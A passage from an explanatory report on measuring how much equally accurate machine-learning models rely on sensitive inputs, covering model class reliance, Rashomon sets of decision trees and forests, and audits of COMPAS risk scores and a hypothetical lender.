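|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.50 | Model 1 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 1.30 | All four good rules tie | 1.65 |
| 3 | 1.04 | Model 2, whose loss is above T | 1.52 |

All three limits are valid, and the one for w = 4 is exact. For the upper end, the search minimises original loss + w × shuffled loss with a negative w, and the limit is (m ÷ T − 1) ÷ w. With w = −0.4, Model 1 gives the smallest sum, m = 0, so the limit is 2.50, which is also exact.

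The lower end is usually easier to compute. When w is positive, minimising the sum is like training a model on a larger dataset that contains the original records and every record with someone else's value of A. A negative weight rewards a model for doing badly on the shuffled records, which can turn a simple training problem into one with many separate dips. Fisher and colleagues assess the difficulty as follows:

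| Class and loss | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Linear models with squared error, with or without a limit on the size of the coefficients | Highly tractable | Highly tractable |
| Kernel regression (predictions based on similarity to a set of reference records) with squared error | Moderately tractable | Moderately tractable |
| Classes in which irrelevant inputs do not improve predictions | Moderately tractable | Potentially intractable |
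| Other classes whose loss is convex | Potentially intractable | Potentially intractable |

For the last row, a method that repeatedly divides up the possible settings still gives valid limits, but they may be very loose when the model has many settings. Neural networks remained an open problem. An auditor can also train many models by any method and keep the accurate ones. The range of reliance among those models may be narrower than the full range for the sample, but it cannot be wider.

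Even when the upper end is easy to compute, it may mean little. Suppose the class is all linear models and the lender's file has two copies of A. Coefficients of 6 and −5.4 give the same predictions for real applicants as 0.6 and 0, but under squared error they raise the reliance on the first copy from 2.13 to 113.5. Larger coefficients raise it further, so the upper end is infinite unless the class limits their size. This happens because shuffling one copy creates combinations no real applicant has, which is the extrapolation that Borgonovo and colleagues criticise in measures that shuffle without restriction. Searching for the highest reliance makes the problem worse because it favours models that give extreme predictions for those combinations. The conditional version that Fisher and colleagues propose avoids them.

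### When the class is wrong

An auditor may want to know how much some unknown relationship relies on an input, even though the chosen class doesn't contain that relationship. Fisher and colleagues simulated this with two correlated inputs and a curved relationship:

- outcome = x₁ + 2x₂ − curvature × (x₁² + x₂²) + noise

They used only linear models and raised the curvature from 0 to 0.5. Each sample had 400 or 800 records, including some for training the reference model, and the margin was a tenth of the noise variance. They computed the range in each of 500 bootstrap samples and formed a 95% interval from the 2.5th percentile of the lower ends to the 97.5th percentile of the upper ends. For comparison, they retrained a single linear model in each of 500 bootstrap samples and used the spread of its reliance.

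The model class reliance intervals contained the true relationship's reliance as often as they should up to a curvature of 0.3, where the standard intervals began to fail. Both failed at 0.4 and above. The model class reliance intervals were typically two to four times wider than the standard ones.

More data generally made the errors worse, because both methods gave narrower intervals around a biased answer. The failures came mostly from the linear class, which no longer had an accurate model with the same reliance as the true relationship. Sampling was a smaller problem, since at least 95.9% of the bootstrap intervals contained the linear class's own range. A narrow interval from a large dataset is therefore poor evidence that the auditor chose a suitable class.

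### Random forests

The original search did not cover random forests, which auditors often meet in practice. Smith, Mansilla and Goulding (2020), in *Model Class Reliance for Random Forests*, estimate the range by rearranging a forest that someone has already trained. To find the highest reliance on a column, their method does the following:

1. Look for splits in each tree where the column could have divided the records in the same way as the column the tree used. These alternatives are called surrogate splits.
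2. Replace the original splits with the surrogates.
3. Group the trees that make identical predictions for every record, and replace each tree with the one in its group that relies most on the column.
4. Measure the permutation importance of the column in the new forest.

To find the lowest reliance, the method replaces the column with a surrogate wherever one exists and picks the least reliant tree in each group. The new forests make the same predictions as the old one on the available records, so the margin is zero. Grouping trees whose predictions are similar but not identical allows a larger margin. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of records, but training the forest requires storing surrogates and using every record for every tree.

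Smith and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated records for which they knew the correct ranges. The outcome depended on whether two yes-or-no inputs differed, so neither was useful alone. A third input was a copy of the second. Any perfect model needs the first input, so shuffling it always lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points. For the second input and its copy, the true range is 0 to 50 points, because a model can use either one. The method recovered all three ranges correctly, while ordinary permutation importance gave only one score per input and did not show that equally accurate models could rely on different inputs.

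They also applied it to breast cancer records, where the forest was right about 96% of the time. Nearly every measurement had a wide range of importance scores, and for each one, an equally accurate forest did not rely on it. This helps explain the scikit-learn example in which an accurate forest seemed to use none of its inputs, since a measurement that scores near zero in one forest could score high in another.

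According to NeurIPS's meta-review of *Model Class Reliance for Random Forests* (2020), one of four referees recommended rejection because the paper lacked a comparison with simple alternatives such as retraining. The meta-reviewer agreed that the comparison was missing. An auditor with a small dataset might do nearly as well by training several hundred forests and keeping the accurate ones, but this could easily miss the extremes of the range.

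### Listing every good tree

For small decision trees, researchers can now list the whole Rashomon set and find both ends of the reliance range exactly. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first method to do this, TreeFARMS. It builds trees piece by piece and abandons a partial tree if it would miss the threshold even with perfect predictions in all its unfinished parts.

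Each tree's score is its error rate plus a penalty for every leaf, and the margin is a percentage of the reference tree's score. The penalty can change which rules qualify. At 0.04 per leaf, Model 2 scores 0.34 with two leaves and the "both" rule scores 0.35 with three, so Model 2 would enter the set first, although it makes more mistakes.

The main obstacle is the number of trees. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees of depth 4 for data with 20 yes-or-no columns. Even the good trees can be too numerous to store. Xin and colleagues found 10¹² of them for a dataset of criminal records in one setting, so their software can also draw random samples of the good trees.

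PRAXIS, the method of Heile and colleagues, gives up the guarantee of finding every good tree in order to run faster. At each possible split, it uses a quick tree-building algorithm to estimate how well the rest of the tree could do, and drops the split if the estimate misses the threshold. It usually recovered almost the whole set while running orders of magnitude faster and using far less memory than earlier methods. In an audit, missing trees can narrow the range of reliance but never widen it. Even if PRAXIS recovered 99% of the trees, the range's endpoints could be wrong, because the tree with the lowest reliance could be among the missing 1%.

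Other evidence on partial lists is fairly encouraging. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranked inputs using a score based on leaving out one input at a time, and compared the rankings from the best tree, the best 100 and the best 10,000. On one set of bank records, the ranking from 10,000 trees had a correlation of 0.64 with the ranking from 100 trees, but −0.22 with the ranking from the single best tree, where 1 would be perfect agreement. However, rankings can stabilize with far fewer trees than it takes to find the highest and lowest reliance on an input.

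*Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) tested both ends of the range for models made of if-then rules, and estimates from samples were consistently close to the results from the full set. Because the two ends do not show how common an input is among the good models, the study also reports the share of models that include each input. At a margin of 0.06, three of the four good rules for the thousand loans use A, and three use P.

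Similar tools now exist for other models. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) collected 1,000 near-optimal models that could each use only 10 of 1,000 simulated inputs, many of them highly correlated. Input 599 appeared in place of input 600 with a similar importance score, so the two were almost interchangeable. If one had been a sensitive attribute and the other its proxy, an auditor who examined a single model would have seen only one of them. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) presents a dashboard for software that trains many types of model automatically. The dashboard displays the three most important inputs for each near-optimal model, but the software provides no importance scores for some complex models, such as stacked ensembles, which combine several models' predictions.

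### The Rashomon importance distribution

The range can vary greatly between samples. In the thousand loans, Model 2 is exactly on the boundary at a margin of 0.06. It would fall outside the margin in nearly half of bootstrap samples, which would raise the lower end of the range from 1.00 to about 1.6.

Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, found the same problem in 500 bootstrap samples from a simulated dataset of 124 records. The number of good trees per sample varied from ten to more than ten thousand. Reliance was measured as a difference, so 0 means no reliance. For one input, it ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good trees in one sample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. The first range suggests that a good model need not rely on the input, and the second that every good model does.

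Their alternative describes the whole spread of importance over many samples:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the records.
2. Find its Rashomon set and compute the input's importance in every model.
3. For each value k, calculate the share of models with an importance of at most k.
4. Repeat many times and average the shares.

By their formula, 738 bootstrap samples are enough to bring the average share at any given k within 0.05 of its limit with 95% confidence. For the original thousand loans and a margin of 0.06, A has an importance of 0 in a quarter of the good rules, 0.15 in half and 0.30 in the remaining quarter.

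Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of simulated data. Its intervals contained the true importance in new datasets about 95% of the time, while each competing method failed almost completely for at least one input. It was also more stable. On noisy data, its intervals from different samples had a median overlap of 0.69, where 1 is perfect, compared with less than 0.55 for model class reliance.

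In a study of HIV-infected cells, the range for one gene included zero in 96.2% of bootstrap samples, so it rarely showed whether the gene mattered. The new method gave a 78.4% chance that the gene's importance was above zero, the highest of any gene. This helps researchers choose which gene to study next, but an auditor cannot read such a figure as the chance that a lender's model uses an attribute, because it counts every good model equally and lenders do not choose among them at random. The method also works only for classes whose Rashomon sets researchers can compute, which in 2023 meant decision trees, linear models and generalised linear models such as logistic regression.

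*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) studies importance across Rashomon sets when the data lack some relevant variables. This applies to lenders' files, which seldom record everything that affects repayment. The paper's proofs use a looser loss threshold for the estimated Rashomon set than for the set of interest.

### Using the range in an audit

The strongest objection is that the range doesn't describe the model that decides people's applications. Models 1 and 2 both belong to a set with a range of 1.00 to 2.50, although one relies entirely on A and the other ignores it. An auditor who can run the lender's model should measure its reliance directly and run a flip test.

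The set excludes inaccurate models, so the lender's model may not be in it. The backward rule that approves only people with A = 0 is far outside the set.

The range is more useful for testing a lender's claim that its model needed the attribute to be accurate. If the lender's model has a reliance of 2.50 and the range at a small margin goes down to 1.00, the lender could have avoided using the attribute with little loss of accuracy. The auditor can report the range at several margins next to the deployed model's reliance, so readers can judge how much loss of accuracy is reasonable.

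Avoiding the attribute does not necessarily make outcomes much more equal. Model 2 has the lowest reliance on A of the four good rules, but its group gap of 80 points is only 10 points smaller than the gap for "both" and "either". An auditor who cares about the gap should search the Rashomon set for the smallest gap instead of the lowest reliance. Once software has listed the set, this takes one pass through the list. Heile and colleagues give fairness as one reason to list the set.

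The same search can also find the range of predictions for a particular person, a use of the Rashomon set that Fisher and colleagues note. For the 100 applicants whose A and P differ, two of the four good rules approve the loan and two refuse it, so the outcome depends on the choice of model.

A dishonest lender can also exploit this freedom. Smith and colleagues warn that someone could pick the model in the set that serves their own aims at other people's expense and still claim to have chosen one with the best performance. If the model is proprietary, nobody else may notice. An auditor could ask the lender to record which alternatives it considered and why it rejected them.

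When an auditor cannot run the model, the range may be the best evidence available. If the model's past scores are public, the auditor can train other models to predict those scores and calculate the range across the accurate ones. Fisher and colleagues show that this range covers the secret model's reliance if the class contains at least one accurate model that relies on the attribute to the same degree. This is a weaker assumption than guessing the secret model's exact form, because the class need not contain that model. But the auditor cannot check the assumption without access to the model, and this was the assumption that failed in the curved simulations.

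## The COMPAS analysis: three measures on the same records

Fisher and colleagues tried this approach on COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), software that estimates the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Northpointe (now Equivant) developed it in 1998 to help corrections departments place and treat offenders, and American courts have since used it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Its formula is secret, so Fisher and colleagues couldn't shuffle a column of input data and rerun it. Instead, they trained other models to imitate its scores and measured how much those models relied on race and sex.

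### A score that outsiders cannot run

COMPAS gives each person a raw score for the risk of violent crime and another for crime in general, then converts each to a number from 1 to 10 by comparison with a local population. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, list the inputs the company has disclosed for the violent score: the person's age, their age when a court first dealt with them, and three scales covering past violence, past noncompliance, and work and education. The company has not disclosed how much weight each input gets.

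Race is not on the list, but some of the questions behind these scales could be proxies for it. The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items, including one about how hard the person finds it to get a job paying above the minimum wage. Northpointe's *Official Response to Science Advances* objects to describing COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs, because most of the items assess what help a person needs and do not affect the risk score.

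In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a defendant's argument that the secrecy of COMPAS violated the right to due process because it prevented him from challenging the tool's scientific validity. The same year, the news organisation ProPublica analysed two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, and accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected that conclusion. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that the gap in false positive rates was even wider at the cut-off Northpointe preferred. A false positive is someone whom COMPAS rated as higher risk but who did not reoffend.

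That dispute was mainly about how often the scores were wrong for each group. Fisher and colleagues used the same public records to study which inputs the scores depend on.

### How the imitation models worked

The outcome in this analysis is the COMPAS violent recidivism score, not whether the person committed another crime. The loss is the squared difference between a model's prediction and that score. An accurate model therefore closely predicts COMPAS scores, whether or not those scores predict crime well.

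Fisher and colleagues divided five inputs into two groups. They called age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony "admissible", and race and sex "inadmissible", but did not intend these labels to be legally precise. The analysis had five steps:

1. Select the 3,373 defendants whose records gave their race as African-American or Caucasian, because there were too few people in the other categories.
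2. Use 500 of them to train a reference model and hold out the other 2,873.
3. Define the class as kernel models that predict a person's score from their similarity to each of the 500 training defendants, with a limit on how complicated the model can be.
4. Set the margin at 10% of the loss found by cross-validation on the 500.
5. Use the held-out records to measure reliance on each group of inputs, shuffling the inputs in a group together as a block.

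Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in the files ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years. Mistakes about who reoffended would not affect a model that predicts COMPAS scores, but mistakes about which defendants to include could.

### What the three measures found

| Measure | Race and sex | Age, prior offences and felony charge |
|---|---|---|
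| Reliance of the reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Retraining ratio | 0.94 | 1.87 |
| Model class reliance | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| 95% bootstrap interval for the range | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

The reference model's squared error rose by 9% when Fisher and colleagues shuffled race and sex. That model is one imitation of COMPAS, and an analyst who trained another might have found a different figure.

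The retraining ratio of 0.94 means that a model trained without race and sex imitated COMPAS slightly better than the reference model did. Extra information can't make the best possible model worse, so the improvement is probably due to chance or to overfitting on only 500 training records. The ratio supports the claim that a model could imitate COMPAS equally well without race and sex. It doesn't show that an accurate imitation must ignore them, and the reference model did not ignore them.

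For the admissible inputs, the results from shuffling (2.78) and retraining (1.87) are more consistent than they look. Under squared error, shuffling inputs raises the loss twice as much as retraining without them if those inputs are unrelated to the others and both models predict the true averages. Here the increases are 178% and 87%, close to a ratio of two.

Only the range bounds how much other accurate models can rely on race and sex. Its upper end of 1.56 means that shuffling those two variables raises the loss by at most 56% for any model in the class whose loss is within the margin. The other two measures can't provide such a bound, because one describes a single model and the other compares two.

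The two ranges also don't overlap, so on these records every accurate model in the class relied more on the admissible inputs than on race and sex. The bootstrap intervals do overlap, between 1.62 and 1.73, so it is less certain that this holds for the wider population of defendants.

Fisher and colleagues cut both ranges off at 1, so a lower end of 1.00 means that some accurate model need not rely on race and sex at all, though the exact minimum may be lower. The upper end of 3.61 for the admissible inputs is the highest reliance that the limit on complexity allows for any model in the class, accurate or not. COMPAS could rely on those inputs more than that.

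Fisher and colleagues also seem to have made a slip in interpreting the intervals. For race and sex, they correctly use the bootstrap limit of 1.73 as the highest reliance compatible with the data under their assumptions. For the admissible inputs, they give the lowest reliance as 1.77, which is the end of the range itself, instead of the corresponding bootstrap limit of 1.62.

### How much is a reliance of 1.56?

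Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex have at most a modest influence on the COMPAS score, and possibly none, but whether 1.56 is modest depends on what it means for a defendant.

Suppose a linear model has one yes-or-no sensitive input and the two groups are equal in size. The input's coefficient is the difference in predicted score between otherwise identical people from the two groups. By Hooker and Mentch's formula, shuffling the input raises the squared error by half the square of this coefficient. A reliance of 1.56 then corresponds to a difference in predicted score of 1.06 times the model's typical error (the square root of its loss). Even a reliance of 1.09 corresponds to a difference of 0.42 times the typical error.

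Figures from Stevenson and Slobogin can be used to convert reliance into COMPAS points. In their sample of 4,020 Broward County cases, the raw violent scores had a standard deviation of 0.86, and a model with seven groups of inputs explained 72% of the variation, leaving a typical error of about 0.46 points. With that error, reliances of 1.09 and 1.56 would correspond to differences of about 0.2 and 0.5 points. A 0.5-point difference is more than half a standard deviation and could easily move someone into a higher risk category.

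These conversions are rough, because Fisher and colleagues used a different kind of model and shuffled two sensitive inputs together. But they show that a ratio can look small when the difference between groups is not. The ratio compares the effect of race and sex with the imitation's total error, which is large because the imitation uses only five inputs.

### From the imitations to COMPAS itself

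To apply the range to COMPAS, Fisher and colleagues assume that their model class contains an accurate model that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on proxies for them that are missing from the records.

The assumption is hard to state exactly because COMPAS reproduces its own scores without error, so its original loss would be zero and the ratio would be undefined. The assumption makes more sense when applied to the average COMPAS score among people with the same five recorded inputs. This matches the simulations by Fisher and colleagues, where the target was the average outcome for given inputs.

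Suppose the lender in the thousand-loan example keeps Model 2 secret but publishes its decisions, and the auditor's records contain A but not P. The best imitation approves everyone with A = 1. It matches 90% of Model 2's decisions, so its loss is 0.10, and shuffling A raises the loss to 0.50. Its reliance on A is therefore 5, even though Model 2 never receives A. If the records also contain P, the best imitation follows P exactly, and shuffling A has no effect.

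Reliance on a proxy can therefore show up in an imitation as reliance on the sensitive attribute if the records lack the proxy, but it shows up as reliance on the proxy if they include it. Both can happen with the Broward County records, which contain none of the 12 questionnaire items on work and education. If COMPAS uses these items and race helps to predict the answers, an imitation will use race in their place. Measuring the imitation's reliance on race is useful for detecting proxies, but it can't show whether COMPAS uses race directly.

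Prior offences, by contrast, are in the records. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that prior misdemeanour convictions may act as a proxy for race, because groups are arrested at disproportionate rates, particularly for misdemeanours and drug offences. Any effect of race that reaches the score through prior offences counts as reliance on an admissible input, so the limit of 1.56 does not cover it.

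The analysis also gives only joint figures for race and sex. The reliance might be mostly on one of them, so the results aren't enough to assess a complaint about race alone.

The bootstrap interval accounts for variation in which defendants are sampled, but not for the possibility that the model class contains no suitable model. The limit of 1.73 therefore holds only if the class does contain one, and the records are not enough to confirm that.

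### Conditional statistical parity

Fisher and colleagues relate their question to the fairness criterion of conditional statistical parity. A decision rule meets this criterion if its decisions do not depend on the sensitive attribute among people with the same legitimate inputs. Fisher and colleagues cite *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017), which uses Broward County data to show that satisfying common definitions of fairness can substantially reduce public safety.

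Under squared error, the average COMPAS score for given inputs has a reliance of exactly 1 on race and sex only if it does not change with race or sex when age, prior offences and charge are held fixed. A reliance above 1 means that average scores differ by race or sex among people with the same age, prior offences and charge, which violates the criterion if those three inputs are the legitimate ones. A reliance of 1 is weaker evidence that the criterion holds, because two groups can have the same average score but different shares of people above a cut-off.

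The result depends heavily on which inputs count as legitimate. Among low-income applicants, the first lender's district rule approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. If income is the only legitimate input, the rule fails by 60 points. If district is also legitimate, the same decisions pass with no gap, because the rule treats all applicants with the same income and district alike.

Fisher and colleagues warn that the criterion becomes superficial when the list of legitimate inputs is too long, and that the list should not include proxies. This warning applies to their own list too. If prior offences partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest, comparing people with the same number of prior offences hides some of the inequality the audit is meant to detect.

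### Later work on age

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to recover part of the COMPAS formula. They started from the company's guide for practitioners, which presents the violent score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and the three scales. If this were literally correct, the lowest score at each age would fall along a straight line. People with no criminal history whose first arrest was at their current age should have those scores.

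The lowest scores followed a curve instead. The violent score fell by about 0.2 points per year up to the age of 22, but by less than 0.03 points per year after 48. Rudin and colleagues subtracted this curve from everyone's score, then trained models to predict the remainder from criminal history and age variables, with and without race. Squaring their errors gives approximate retraining ratios for race:

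| Model | Typical error without race | Typical error with race | Retraining ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.472 | 0.464 | 1.03 |
| Random forest | 0.460 | 0.447 | 1.06 |
| Boosted trees | 0.452 | 0.443 | 1.04 |
| Support vector machine | 0.462 | 0.447 | 1.07 |

Rudin and colleagues conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. The figures support a weak dependence better than they support the paper's statement that including race doesn't improve accuracy. Including race improved accuracy slightly in all four models, though without a measure of spread it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was noise.

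ProPublica could have overestimated the role of race because its regression divided age into only three broad bands. The median age was 27 for African-American defendants and 33 for Caucasian defendants, and scores fall steeply with age among young defendants. Within a band, the regression could therefore attribute some of the effect of age to race. The kernel models of Fisher and colleagues can fit a curved relationship between age and score, so this problem should affect them much less.

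Stevenson and Slobogin found an even larger role for age. Age alone explained 57% of the variation in violent scores, while race and sex together explained 10%. Removing age from the model with all seven groups of inputs reduced the explained variation by 48 percentage points, from 72% to about 24%, which is a retraining ratio of about 2.7 in terms of loss. Removing any other group, including race or sex, reduced it by at most 5 points, a ratio of no more than about 1.2.

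All three analyses suggest that race adds little to a prediction of the violent score once age and criminal history are known. But they used overlapping records from one county, so they don't independently confirm one another. Rudin and colleagues also argue that fitting COMPAS scores to ProPublica's few variables can't validly explain COMPAS, because those variables stand in for missing ones in the fitted models. They direct this criticism at other researchers, including Stevenson and Slobogin, but it also applies to the models Fisher and colleagues built to imitate COMPAS, unless the aim is to count the use of proxies missing from the data as reliance on race.

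Low reliance on race would not make outcomes equal. Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicts an arrest within two years for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. A permutation test would show no reliance on race, because the rule uses only age. Its false positive rate was still about 10 percentage points higher for African-American defendants than for Caucasian defendants, because more of the African-American defendants were young.

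### The developer's reply

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza of Northpointe replied to the work on age. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote them as saying that the formula in the guide was "clearly informal" and that details of how the model transforms its variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues take this to mean that COMPAS may treat age nonlinearly, as they had proposed. The guide is therefore a poor basis for an audit, because an outsider cannot tell which parts of it are exact.

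Jackson and Mendoza also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship between criminal history and the general score. Using the wrong variable may therefore partly explain their earlier finding that COMPAS depends only weakly on criminal history. The estimates for race could have a similar weakness, because they also depend on how well the models account for criminal history.

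Jackson and Mendoza say, on the company's behalf, that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its risk variables, logic and scoring process. Rudin and colleagues object that the people being scored do not. If the company is right, a county could audit COMPAS without building an imitation of it. The county could shuffle the work and education answers as a block, rerun the real formula, and measure the changes in accuracy, individual scores and the gap between groups.

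A county would also need to use its own recent records. The Broward County scores date from 2013 and 2014. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a 2026 study of a jail in New Mexico, notes that risk tools need continual revalidation because institutions and the people in them change.
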